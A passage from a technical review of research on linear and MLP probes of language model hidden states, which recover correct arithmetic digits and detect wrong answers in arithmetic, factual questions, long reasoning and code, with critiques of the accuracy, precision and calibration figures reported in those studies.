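| 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 99% | 1.04% (Gemma's natural rate) | 4% |

Balancing the data makes Sun and colleagues' result informative, because their probes can't simply be copying the model's output. But a probe could still be highly accurate on the model's errors even if the hidden state didn't contain the correct digit, because of how the sample mixes easy and difficult sums.

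Suppose the hidden state reveals only that a total is within 10 of a multiple of 100, such as 800, and which of the two possible hundreds digits the model is more likely to output. Suppose also that all of Gemma's errors occur on such totals, as they would if every error came from a close carry. About one in five random sums has a total this close to a multiple of 100. The sample would then contain about 400 wrong sums, all with such totals, and about 400 correct sums, of which about 80 have such totals. A probe that always chose the other digit for these totals would be right on all 400 wrong sums and on the remaining 320 correct ones. Its accuracy would be 90% on the whole sample, and its error-only accuracy would be 100%.

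Such a probe would be nearly useless outside the sample. About 64,000 of Gemma's short sums would be doubtful, but the model gets only 3,329 short sums wrong, so choosing the rejected digit would be a mistake about 95% of the time. The hidden state would contain the same information inside and outside the sample, but the best way to use it depends on how common errors are.

Sun and colleagues' probes may well do better than this rule, since its assumptions are extreme. The probes' accuracies alone can't rule it out, though. Pairing the wrong sums with correct ones that have the same close carries would settle the question, because the rule would fail on every correct sum.

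### Correct digits at difficult carries

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) report less favourable results in *The Lookahead Limitation*. They trained linear probes to predict all three digits of the correct sum of two three-digit numbers from the hidden state that the model uses to write its first digit. They used 4,500 random sums for training and 500 for testing. In Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, which write one digit at a time, the probes decoded the hundreds digit with high accuracy. Accuracy for the ones digit stayed below 24% at every layer, and accuracy for the tens digit was in between. In Llama 3 8B, which writes a three-digit total as a single token, the probes could decode all three digits.

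Baeumel and colleagues infer that the models look only one column ahead to predict a carry. The hundreds digit depends on whether the tens column produces a carry. There is no carry if the tens digits add up to 8 or less, and always one if they add up to 10 or more. If they add up to 9, the answer depends on the ones column, as in 147 + 255, where the carry from 7 + 5 raises the tens sum to 10 and the hundreds digit from 3 to 4. A model that ignores the ones column can't reliably get the hundreds digit right in such cases.

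They tested this on separate sets of 100 sums for each kind of carry. When the tens digits added up to 9, Gemma got the hundreds digit right 81% of the time if the ones column produced a carry and 86% if it did not. For Mistral, the figures were 77% and 71%. On the other kinds of sum, both models were right at least 99% of the time. The errors occur where Baeumel and colleagues predicted, but both models do clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, so some information about the ones column must influence the hundreds digit.

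Their estimate of overall accuracy needs a correction in the same direction. They treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, and so predict 97.4% accuracy for the hundreds digit, close to Gemma's 97.1%. But 9 is the most common sum, produced by 10 of the 100 possible pairs. A model that guessed whenever the sum was 9 would be right about 95% of the time overall, and Gemma does better than that.

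On the same sets, Baeumel and colleagues' probes for the correct hundreds and tens digits also did worse when the tens digits added up to 9. So the correct digit was hardest to decode where the models made their errors. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' result, although the models and probes differ.

The training data may explain part of the conflict. Only about 450 of Baeumel and colleagues' 4,500 training sums would have tens digits that add up to 9, and the model gets most of those right. If the hidden state is ambiguous, a probe trained on these sums does best by agreeing with the model. In Sun and colleagues' training set, ambiguous sums that the model got wrong probably outnumber those it got right, so a probe does best by disagreeing with the model. Two probes could therefore use the same information yet differ widely in their error-only accuracy.

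### Carry potential

Wen and colleagues explained quantitatively what makes a carry ambiguous. They had Qwen3-4B add 10,000 sets of three ten-digit numbers and focused on the final-layer hidden state from which the model writes the fifth digit of the total. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so no error they analysed could result from an earlier one.

Each digit of a total depends on two quantities. The raw sum *r* is the sum of the digits in its column, without any carry. The carry *c* comes in from the columns to the right, and with three numbers it can be 0, 1 or 2. The correct digit is the last digit of *r* + *c*. Wen and colleagues replace the whole-number carry with a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

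$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots, \qquad c = \lfloor \Phi \rfloor$$

Here $r_1$ is the raw sum of the next column to the right, $r_2$ is the raw sum of the column after that, and so on. The brackets mean rounding down.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the raw sums are 5 for the hundreds, 14 for the tens and 11 for the ones. The carry potential for the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6, which matches the total of 651. An estimate of the potential can be off by more without changing the carry when the true value is far from a whole number. At 1.51, a slightly wrong estimate would still give the right carry. For the hundreds column of 327 + 471, the potential is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98, so overestimating it by 0.02 produces a false carry.

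Wen and colleagues propose that the model works with a noisy estimate of the potential and rounds that down. They call this the noisy quantization model. If the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and δ is the decimal part of Φ, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error} \mid \Phi) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

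where *Q*(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The first term covers noise that pushes the estimate below the whole number, so that the model carries too little. The second covers noise that pushes it up to the next whole number, so that it carries too much.

With σ = 0.05, the chance of an error is practically zero at a potential of 1.51, but 2% at 0.90, 16% at 0.95 and 34% at 0.98. The error rate should therefore be flat and low between whole numbers and rise steeply near them. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-4B's off-by-one errors, and the formula fitted them best with σ at about 0.05 (*R*² = 0.80). Off-by-one errors made up 93% of the 705 errors they classified at the fifth digit.

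The pattern also appeared in Qwen3-8B, where the noise level was about 0.05 on twelve-digit numbers, and in Gemma 3 4B, where it was about 0.07 on ten-digit numbers. The noise grew with the number of addends. For Qwen3-4B, it was 0.12 with four addends and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, hardly any safe region is left between consecutive whole numbers.

The formula seems to describe where errors occur better than how many there are. For random numbers, the decimal part of the potential is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and averaging the formula over that range gives an error rate of about 0.8σ. With σ = 0.05, that is 4% per digit, so the model should get roughly two-thirds of the totals entirely right. In a separate experiment adding three ten-digit numbers, Qwen3-4B got only 28.1% of the totals right. The noise may be larger at some digits than the overall fit suggests, or other kinds of error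 may matter more.

### What the noise means for recovering a digit

In Wen and colleagues' visualisations, hidden states form a cluster for each digit the model is about to write. States whose raw sums end in the same digit lie along a path that runs from one cluster to the next as the carry potential rises. Most errors are in the sparse stretches between clusters. Distances in the original, unprojected hidden states show the same order, so the path is not merely a product of the visualisation. Moving a state along the path could change the digit the model wrote in the examples they tested.

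Whether a probe can recover the correct digit depends on where the noise enters. Suppose the true potential is 0.98 and the model's estimate is 1.02. If the hidden state contains only the estimate, a probe cannot distinguish this case from one in which the true potential is 1.02. On ordinary sums, the best guess in both cases is to carry 1, as the model does. A probe can do better than the model only if the hidden state contains a more accurate estimate than the one the model rounds, or if the model rounds at slightly the wrong point. Wen and colleagues believe that models often keep a correct potential but fail when they choose the digit.

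Their probes at the fifth digit show which parts of the computation are decodable. They used logistic regression for each of these quantities:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model output | 98.81% |
| Raw sum (last digit) | 98.60% |
| Carry | 96.84% |
| Ground-truth digit | 94.85% |

If the probes for the raw sum and the carry erred independently, both would be right 95.5% of the time, only slightly above the accuracy of the probe for the ground-truth digit. That probe may therefore in effect be adding the raw sum and the carry, and the hidden state may contain no separate copy of the correct digit. This is the weaker version of the rival explanation for Sun and colleagues' result. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that carries are also decodable in Olmo 3 7B.

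There is fairly strong evidence that the hidden states still encode the raw sum when the model outputs a wrong digit. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong digits, a larger probe predicted the full raw sum, from 0 to 27, with 89.35% accuracy. Even if it was correct for every right digit, it must have been correct for at least 78.7% of the wrong ones. Choosing the digit the model rejects would not help the probe, because the raw sum doesn't depend on the carry. So when Qwen3-4B gets a digit wrong, it has usually added the column correctly and made its mistake in the carry.

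The 94.85% accuracy for the ground-truth digit supports a much weaker conclusion about cases where the model is wrong. Wen and colleagues balanced each probe's data by the quantity it predicts, so they balanced this probe's data by digit, not by whether the model was right. If 13.7% of the model's digits were wrong, as in their later correction experiment, the probe's accuracy on those digits could be as low as 62%. If 5% or fewer were wrong, it could be as low as zero.

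### Replacing the output with the probe's answer

Wen and colleagues trained an MLP probe to predict the correct digit, then replaced every digit the model wrote with the probe's prediction. This fixed 31.73% of the wrong digits for Qwen3-4B, 34.05% for Gemma 3 4B, and 42.22% for Qwen3-8B, which added twelve-digit numbers.

The 31.73% and 94.85% figures come from different probes. The 94.85% is from logistic regression at the fifth digit, on data with an equal number of examples of each correct digit. The 31.73% is from an MLP that Wen and colleagues trained on all positions in the total. They also used the corrected answers to compare several repair methods, including one that combines a probe for the raw sum with one for the carry potential.

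Still, a probe can have high overall accuracy and rarely recover the correct digit when the model is wrong. In the replacement experiment, 89.13% of all digits were right with the MLP's digits. Since the model had got 13.74% of them wrong, the bound guarantees an error-only accuracy of only 21%, and the probe in fact missed the correct digit in about two out of three errors. Someone who saw only the overall accuracy might conclude that the correct digit is nearly always decodable.

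In the experiment, replacing the digits raised accuracy from 86.26% to 89.13%, even though the probe made 2.35% of the previously correct digits wrong. A probe with access only to the estimate the model rounds could not have produced this gain on ordinary sums, unless the model's rounding was biased. The hidden state therefore appears to contain a somewhat better estimate of the carry than the output reflects, but this MLP could not extract it for most errors.

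The 32% here is far below the minimum of 80% in Sun and colleagues' data. Adding three ten-digit numbers is harder than adding two three-digit ones, and the carry may be noisier. The mix of training examples probably matters too. Only about 14% of the digits were wrong here, compared with half of Sun and colleagues' sums, so a probe that can't resolve an ambiguous carry again does best by predicting the model's own output. To separate the two effects, one could train a probe on each mix and test both probes on the same wrong digits, alongside correct digits with equally ambiguous carries.

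### Correct values that the model only has to copy

In arithmetic, it is hard to tell whether the model computed the correct value. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, avoided this problem by stating the correct value in the prompt. A typical prompt assigns the word "apple" to one name and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, and then asks for the value of the first name. They call a wrong answer a procedural hallucination when the prompt determines the right one.

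To provoke such errors, they inserted the wrong word twelve more times in the filler. They ran Qwen2.5-3B on 800 prompts per setting. They trained a linear probe to predict the correct word from the final-layer hidden states on half of the prompts, and tested it on the other half. The last column below covers only trials in which the model chose a wrong word. There were about 50 candidate words, so random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

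| Task | Filler length (tokens) | Model is right | Probe is right when the model picks a wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, one value each | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two names, one value each | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| One name, first of several values | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| One name, first of several values | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

The 73.9% accuracy is the best of the four results, and it was measured on roughly 200 wrong answers. At the middle layer, the probe was right only 8.3% of the time in the same setting. The correct word therefore becomes decodable at this token somewhere in the second half of the network, even when the model then outputs a different one.

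Karim and colleagues conclude that the hidden state encodes the answer but the model doesn't route it to the output. The comparison with 2% makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. In the task with two names, the prompt assigns only two of the candidate words as values. A probe that could identify those two words, but not which name each belongs to, would be right half the time by guessing. It could do better by choosing the word that the model is not about to output. The model was wrong in 80% of the trials with the shorter filler, so training on them would favor that strategy, as training on Sun and colleagues' balanced sample might.

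Decoding "apple" therefore shows that the final hidden state still identifies a word the model read hundreds of tokens earlier, but not that the state marks this word as the answer. With the longer filler, the model was wrong every time, so a probe that could identify both words would have been right every time by picking the word the model didn't output. The actual probe was right in only 39% of the trials, so a probe of this kind often could no longer even identify the correct word.

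## Flagging wrong arithmetic results

Flagging an error takes less information than correcting it, because a detector can raise a justified alarm without determining the right digit.

### Two designs

The direct design is a single classifier trained on hidden states labelled "right" or "wrong". The classifier can use anything in the hidden state that separates the two groups, including signs that a sum is difficult. It can flag a result as wrong, but it doesn't provide the correct answer.

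The comparison design trains two digit probes, one to predict the model's output and one to predict the ground truth, and flags an error when their predictions differ. The ground-truth probe's prediction then serves as the proposed correction. Training requires no right-or-wrong labels, but the examples must include many wrong answers. Otherwise, the ground-truth probe may learn to predict the model's output, and the two probes will rarely differ.

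When the model is right, both probes should output the same digit, so a mistake by just one of them makes them disagree and triggers a false alarm. If the probes were 92% and 90% accurate on sums the model got right and erred independently, both would be correct on only 83% of those sums, and nearly all the rest would be false alarms. If both probes make the same mistake, such as reading a 7 as an 8, they still agree and don't trigger a flag.

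A detector needs the output probe only to flag an error before the model writes the digit. Once the digit is written, the detector can compare it with the digit predicted by the ground-truth probe, as Wen and colleagues did in one experiment.

### Five detectors for three-digit sums

Sun and colleagues built five detectors from the circular, logistic and MLP probes to predict whether the first digit of Gemma 2 2B's answer would be right. They used the same balanced sample of 800 sums as before.

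| Detector | How it flags an error | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate circular probes | the two digits differ | 9,216 |
| Separate logistic probes | the two digits differ | 46,080 |
| Separate MLP probes | the two digits differ | 2,370,580 |
| Joint circular probe | a score computed from two angles | 9,216 |
| Single MLP | direct classification as right or wrong | 1,181,186 |

In early layers, all five detectors had accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. In late layers, most passed 90%, and some approached 95%. The single MLP, which uses the direct design, gave the best result, at layer 25. Detectors for Phi-3 also passed 90% in its deeper layers.

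The number of worked examples in the prompt made little difference. The best detector reached 94.6% accuracy with none, 95.8% with one and 95.4% with two. On 240 test sums, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so these differences could easily be chance. The figures are probably also slightly too high, because each is the best of 130 results (five detectors at each of 26 layers) and Sun and colleagues describe no separate validation set.

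The only reported baseline is guessing, which is easy to beat on this task. If all of Gemma's errors occurred on totals within 10 of a multiple of 100, a rule that flagged every such total would also be 90% accurate on balanced data, without using hidden states. Gemma's errors may be less concentrated than that, but an accuracy just above 90% doesn't by itself show that a detector is detecting anything beyond the difficulty of the sum.

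### The joint circular detector

The joint circular detector is meant to compare two digits, but its formula treats a digit that is too high differently from one that is too low. In the preprint, the output is $\hat{y}_c = \sigma(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$, where 1 means the model is right. Suppose θ₁ is the angle for the model output and θ₂ the angle for the ground truth, with 36 degrees (0.63 radians) between neighbouring digits. If both digits are 7, the output is 0.5. If the model writes 8 instead of 7, the output is σ(0.63) = 0.65, and if it writes 6, the output is 0.35. A digit that is too high would therefore score higher than the correct digit, and no single threshold can separate correct digits from errors in both directions.

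The detector can still work because joint training does not tie the two angles to digits. Training can set the four weight vectors so that the difference is positive for most right answers and negative for most wrong ones. The result is an unusual form of direct classifier, so its accuracy is not evidence that it compares an output digit with a correct one.

Anyone who wants a real comparison could use the cosine of the difference, which is the same in both directions and also handles the step from 9 to 0:

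$$\hat{y}_c = \sigma\big(k\,[\cos(\theta_1 - \theta_2) - c\,]\big)$$

With *k* = 50 and *c* = 0.9, the output is 0.99 for equal digits and 0.01 for neighbouring digits. The preprint has a minor inconsistency that could mislead anyone who reimplements the separate detectors. In the main text, the rule returns 1 when the probes disagree, but in the appendix it returns 1 when they agree.

### Why correctness is harder to decode than digits

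Wen and colleagues' logistic regression for predicting whether an answer is correct reached only 82.41% on the final layer, well below their probes for digits and carries. They attribute this to the lack of a separate error signal, since most errors lie in the sparse regions between the digit clusters.

This arrangement suits digit probes. Logistic regression has a weight vector for each digit and only has to tell the clusters apart. A correctness probe has a single weight vector, and it has to give a high score inside every cluster and a low score between them. If the path between two clusters were straight, that would be impossible. A state part of the way from cluster centre *a* to cluster centre *b* has the score

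$$w \cdot \big[(1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\, b\big] = (1-\lambda)\,(w \cdot a) + \lambda\,(w \cdot b)$$

which always lies between the scores of the two centres. If both centres count as "right", so does everything between them. The probe's 82.41% must therefore come from curves in the paths or from some other difference between right and wrong answers.

A more flexible probe might do considerably better. One that recovered the model's noisy estimate of the carry potential exactly could flag every digit whose estimate was within 0.088 of a whole number. At Wen and colleagues' noise level of 0.05, their formula implies that this probe would catch about 96% of the carry errors and wrongly flag about 14% of the correct digits, for an accuracy of 91% on balanced data. So the low score reflects the limits of logistic regression as well as the arrangement of the hidden states. Sun and colleagues'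 direct classifier was an MLP and was tested on easier sums, so its accuracy shouldn't be compared directly with 82.41%.

Some errors do not lie near a boundary. Wen and colleagues isolated the errors in which a probe could not recover the raw sum and found their hidden states scattered across distant regions. A detector that measures only closeness to a boundary would miss many of these errors.

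### What 95% accuracy means when errors are rare

The share of flags that are real errors, called the precision, depends on the error rate, which is 1.04% for Gemma's short sums but about 50% in the balanced data. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives a formula for the precision, which in shorter notation is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

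Here *p* is the error rate, *R* (recall) is the share of errors the detector flags, and *F* (the false-positive rate) is the share of correct answers it flags.

A detector that is right 95% of the time on both right and wrong sums would flag about 3,163 of the 3,329 errors among all 319,972 sums, along with 15,832 of the 316,643 right answers. Only about 17% of its flags would be real errors. If the error rate were instead the 13.74% per digit that Wen and colleagues measured for ten-digit numbers, 75% of its flags would be real errors.

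An accuracy of 95% on balanced data doesn't guarantee the 17% precision on ordinary sums, because it fixes only the average of the detector's accuracies on right and wrong answers. A detector that caught 90% of errors and flagged no right answers would have the same accuracy and a precision of 100%, while one that caught every error and flagged 10% of right answers would have the same accuracy and a precision of 9.5%. Sun and colleagues don't report separate accuracies for right and wrong answers on the balanced sums, so the precision of their detectors on ordinary sums is unknown.

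### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold for flagging a sum reduces false alarms but misses more errors. The table below shows this tradeoff for 10,000 of Gemma's sums, 104 of them wrong. Its figures are based on the assumption that suspicion scores follow two normal distributions of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, spaced so that a single threshold would classify 95% of each group correctly.

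| False-positive rate | False alarms | Errors caught | Errors missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 102 | 2 | 9% |
| 5% | 495 | 99 | 5 | 17% |
| 1% | 99 | 87 | 17 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 60 | 44 | 86% |

All four rows describe the same detector, with an AUROC of 0.99. The best row depends on how bad a missed error is compared with having to check a flagged sum. If a missed error is 100 times as bad, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above about 1%, so even the first row could be sensible. If every flag interrupts a person, the last row may be the only tolerable one.

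Wen and colleagues' repair method shows the same tradeoff on real data. It uses one probe for the raw sum and another for the carry potential, and checks whether the printed digit fits both. A tolerance sets how far off the estimated potential can be before the digit counts as inconsistent. For example, if the estimate is 1.96 and the tolerance is 0.1, a carry of either 1 or 2 is acceptable. The method changes every digit it flags, so the reported share of changed digits gives approximate recall and precision. The last row shows the same calculation for a ground-truth MLP whose output is compared with the printed digit.

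| Detector (Qwen3-4B) | Right digits flagged | Wrong digits flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check, tolerance 0 | 5.9% | 53% | 59% |
| Consistency check, tolerance 0.05 | 3.3% | 41% | 67% |
| Consistency check, tolerance 0.1 | 1.9% | 35% | 75% |
| Ground-truth probe against printed digit | 2.4% | 37% | 71% |

The strictest check catches the most errors, but when Wen and colleagues replaced every digit it flagged, the share of totals that were entirely correct fell from 28.1% to 23.2%. With a tolerance of 0.12, the best they tried, the share instead rose to 33.0%. Most of the false alarms came from the carry. In a test without tolerance, the check changed 6.1% of correct digits. Supplying the true carry reduced this to 1.0%, while supplying the true raw sum reduced it only to 5.4%.

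The ground-truth MLP's accuracies on right and wrong digits average about 67%, well below the direct correctness probe's 82.41%. The direct probe had the advantage of training on equal numbers of right and wrong examples, and Wen and colleagues tested it at one digit position rather than all of them. Still, the gap is consistent with the comparison design working poorly when most training answers are right. The direct design is the better starting point for someone who only needs to detect errors.

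A rule that flags any disagreement between two digits also has no threshold to adjust. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which sets classifier thresholds to a target false-positive rate, shows a related problem with coarse scores. For BERT, a small language model with finely graded scores, recall rose smoothly from 96.8% to 99.5% as the target went from 0.1% to 1%. For GPT-4o, whose scores are coarser, recall stayed at 56.4% over the same range, then jumped to 88.7% at a target of 5%. A comparison detector can get a graded score from the probability that the ground-truth probe assigns to the printed digit, with a lower probability making the answer more suspect.

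Setting a threshold for a target false-positive rate requires only right answers, which are plentiful when errors are rare. For a 1% rate, the threshold is the suspicion score that only 1% of held-out right answers exceed. Setting it reliably takes many right answers. Sun and colleagues' test set contains about 120 right sums, so a 1% rate would correspond to about one false alarm. Even a detector with no false alarms on that set could have an actual false-positive rate of up to 2.5%.

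### Which figures to report

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate it would be to always choose the most common label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correctness probe for Qwen3-1.7B with 82.4% accuracy, almost exactly the same as Wen and colleagues' probe. But always choosing the more common label would have scored 80.0%, compared with 50% on Wen and colleagues' balanced data. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe scored 94.3%, and always choosing the more common label would have scored 91.8%.

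How much a user can trust a flag depends on precision at the real error rate. A developer can measure this precision on an unselected sample, or calculate it from the recall and the false-positive rate if the balanced test set contains typical right and wrong answers.

Recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate measures the share of errors a detector catches while raising few false alarms. It can differ substantially between detectors with similar AUROC. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam using one to ten spam examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of spam examples by adding ones written by a language model raised AUROC by 0.026 on average and recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.104.

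They also found that using all the available negative examples usually worked better than discarding most of them to balance the training set. For the five best probes, the larger set raised recall by 0.093 on email spam and 0.034 on dishonest answers, but lowered it by 0.031 on spam text messages. A developer with a handful of wrong sums and thousands of right ones must also decide whether to discard most of the right ones, although none of these tasks involved arithmetic.

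Calibration matters when a user treats the score as a probability. If a detector is calibrated, about 30% of the answers it gives a 30% chance of error are wrong. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) uses a standard measure called expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its size.

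A detector calibrated on balanced data is badly miscalibrated at Gemma's error rate. If right and wrong answers are otherwise typical of their groups, the correction is to multiply the odds of an error by the real odds:

$$\frac{P_{\text{real}}}{1-P_{\text{real}}} = \frac{P_{\text{balanced}}}{1-P_{\text{balanced}}} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

On balanced data, a score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that an answer is wrong. Gemma gets only 1.04% of its sums wrong, so these odds must be multiplied by 0.0104/0.9896, which gives about 0.2 to 1, or a 17% chance of an error. The balanced score would have to be about 99% for that chance to reach 50%. Good calibration alone is not enough, because a detector that gave every sum a 1.04% chance of being wrong would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

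## Predicting errors in factual questions, reasoning and code

The digits in an addition problem determine the correct answer, but a model asked who wrote a book has to recall the name from training, and its hidden states may not contain it. Outside arithmetic, researchers have therefore mostly used probes to predict whether an answer is right or to pick the right one from a list of candidates.

Picking the correct answer from several answers to the same question is a stricter test of a probe than predicting errors across different questions. Most errors occur on hard questions, so a probe that only detects whether a question is hard can predict errors well. But it can't pick between two answers to the same question, because the question is equally hard for both.

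### Factual answers

The linear detectors that Orgad and colleagues trained on the exact answer token outperformed two methods that need no training. One uses the scores or probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The other, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability of the reply "True". The table gives AUROCs for the detectors and for the best variant of each untrained method.

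| Task and model | Token scores | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Mistral 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Trivia, Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Maths, Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Maths, Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Pronouns, Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Pronouns, Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The probe's lead over token scores ranges from 0.04 for Llama on trivia to 0.33 for Mistral on pronouns. The pronoun questions come from Winobias, where the model has to say which of two people a pronoun refers to. Half of the sentences go against gender stereotypes. If the model mostly fails on those, a probe could predict its errors by detecting the clash with the stereotype, without detecting which answer is true. The results fit this explanation, since probes at the end of the question already reached 0.82 and 0.80 before the model had answered. The probes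 also had the advantage of being trained on the same task, and most of their lead disappears on tasks that need a different skill.

Some kinds of error are much easier to predict than others. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. They trained probes to predict the group from a single answer, generated by always picking the most likely next token (greedy decoding). Across four models, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers. It was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

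*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* similarly reports that standard detectors reliably find factual errors whose hidden states form separate clusters, but miss errors whose hidden states largely overlap with those of correct answers. A probe may therefore be weakest on a model's consistent mistakes. Checking whether several sampled answers agree would miss these too.

### Intermediate answers in long reasoning

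Reasoning models write out long working before their final answer, and often reach an answer, question it and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether each of these intermediate answers was right. They split the working at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to extract the answer from each part and compare it with the correct one. The probe's input was the last-layer hidden state at the end of each part. The probes could include a hidden layer, but a linear probe often performed best in the search over settings.

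For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the probes' AUROC was 0.82 on school word problems (GSM8K), 0.84 on competition problems (MATH), 0.80 on harder competition problems (AIME) and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probes were fairly well calibrated, with expected calibration errors between 0.01 and 0.14 across six models and four datasets. The best AUROC, above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, was measured on 104 intermediate answers to only 25 problems.

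These figures don't show how well the probe distinguishes right from wrong attempts at the same problem. The MATH test set for the Llama model has 3,380 intermediate answers to 491 problems, about seven per problem, and the AUROC pools them all. If every attempt at an easy problem were right and every attempt at a hard one wrong, a probe that only recognised hard problems would have an AUROC of 1.

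Zhang and colleagues also tested how early the probe can predict the outcome. On MATH, its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through an attempt, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. The problem stays the same throughout, so the rise near the end suggests that the probe also uses information about the attempt. However, about 77% of the model's intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would be nearly as accurate as the probe at its best.

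A probe on an ordinary Llama model without this reasoning training did much worse on MATH. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. The amount of data may also matter. The ordinary model gave one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model's probe.

Zhang and colleagues used the probe to save computation by stopping the reasoning model at the first intermediate answer with a probe score above 0.85. The model wrote 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without stopping. With a threshold of 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens and accuracy stayed at 88.6%. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was less accurate, at 82.5% compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same number of tokens.

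They conclude that the model encodes whether its answer is correct but doesn't use this information efficiently. The savings are weak evidence of this inefficiency. Unless training penalises length, checking an answer that is probably right doesn't count against the model, so continued checking doesn't show that the model ignores the information.

### Code the model has not yet written

Automated tests can check code, so correctness labels are more reliable than for free-text answers. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) had Qwen3-4B attempt 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Its first attempt passed the tests on 178 tasks (40%). A probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.881.

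Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its influence, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers, predicting it from the prompt's length in tokens, *L*, and kept only the difference:

$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j - (\hat{\alpha}_j + \hat{\beta}_j L)$$

Suppose the line for one of these numbers starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.002 per token. Its prediction for a 500-token prompt is 1.1, which is subtracted from an actual value of 1.4 to leave 0.3. Di Cicco fitted the lines on only the training tasks, then applied them to both the training and test tasks. A probe on the adjusted hidden states still had an AUROC of 0.842.

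Subtracting a straight-line fit leaves any curved relationship with prompt length in place. This probably matters little here, because three more flexible models that used only prompt length reached an AUROC of at most 0.657. The reported margins of error, about 0.01, are too small because they reflect variation between 50 random splits of the same 444 tasks and omit the uncertainty from having so few tasks. With 178 passes and 266 failures, a more realistic margin for the probe's AUROC of 0.88 is about 0.035, which still leaves it far ahead of prompt length.

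A more serious problem is that length is a poor measure of difficulty. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, but Di Cicco did not use these labels as a baseline. Suppose each level made up a third of the tasks and the model passed 80% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones, which would match its overall pass rate. The labels alone would then predict success with an AUROC of 0.82. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states improved accuracy on factual questions by at most about three points over the best baseline, which could include a question's difficulty category.

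The study also cut off each program at 1,024 tokens, so a task that needed a longer solution counted as a failure. The probe could therefore be predicting the solution's length, and removing the effect of prompt length would not prevent that.

A warning based only on difficulty could still be useful. When Di Cicco gave the model the error messages and up to four more attempts, it solved only 20 of the 266 tasks it had failed. Sending such tasks to a stronger model from the start would avoid most of these wasted attempts.

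### Choosing between answers to the same question

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested whether a probe could tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, while a detector using output probabilities and features of the question did so in 52%, close to guessing. With so few pairs, the probe's true rate could be from about 64% to 83%. The probe may also be detecting when the model will answer, since the right answer came later than the wrong one in 78% of all 237 pairs in the same set of answers.

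Orgad and colleagues used their error detector to choose among the 30 sampled answers to each question. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried, and by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions. The largest gains should be interpreted cautiously because the groups were defined by the same kind of repeated sampling. In one group, at least half of the sampled answers were the same wrong answer, so a majority vote is wrong almost by definition, and any method that sometimes picks a different answer will look good by comparison. The detector improved accuracy little on questions the model mostly answered correctly.

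### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea that a model "knows" more than it outputs into something measurable. For each question, they collect correct and wrong answers and form every pair of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's knowledge, according to a given scoring method, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

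$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}$$

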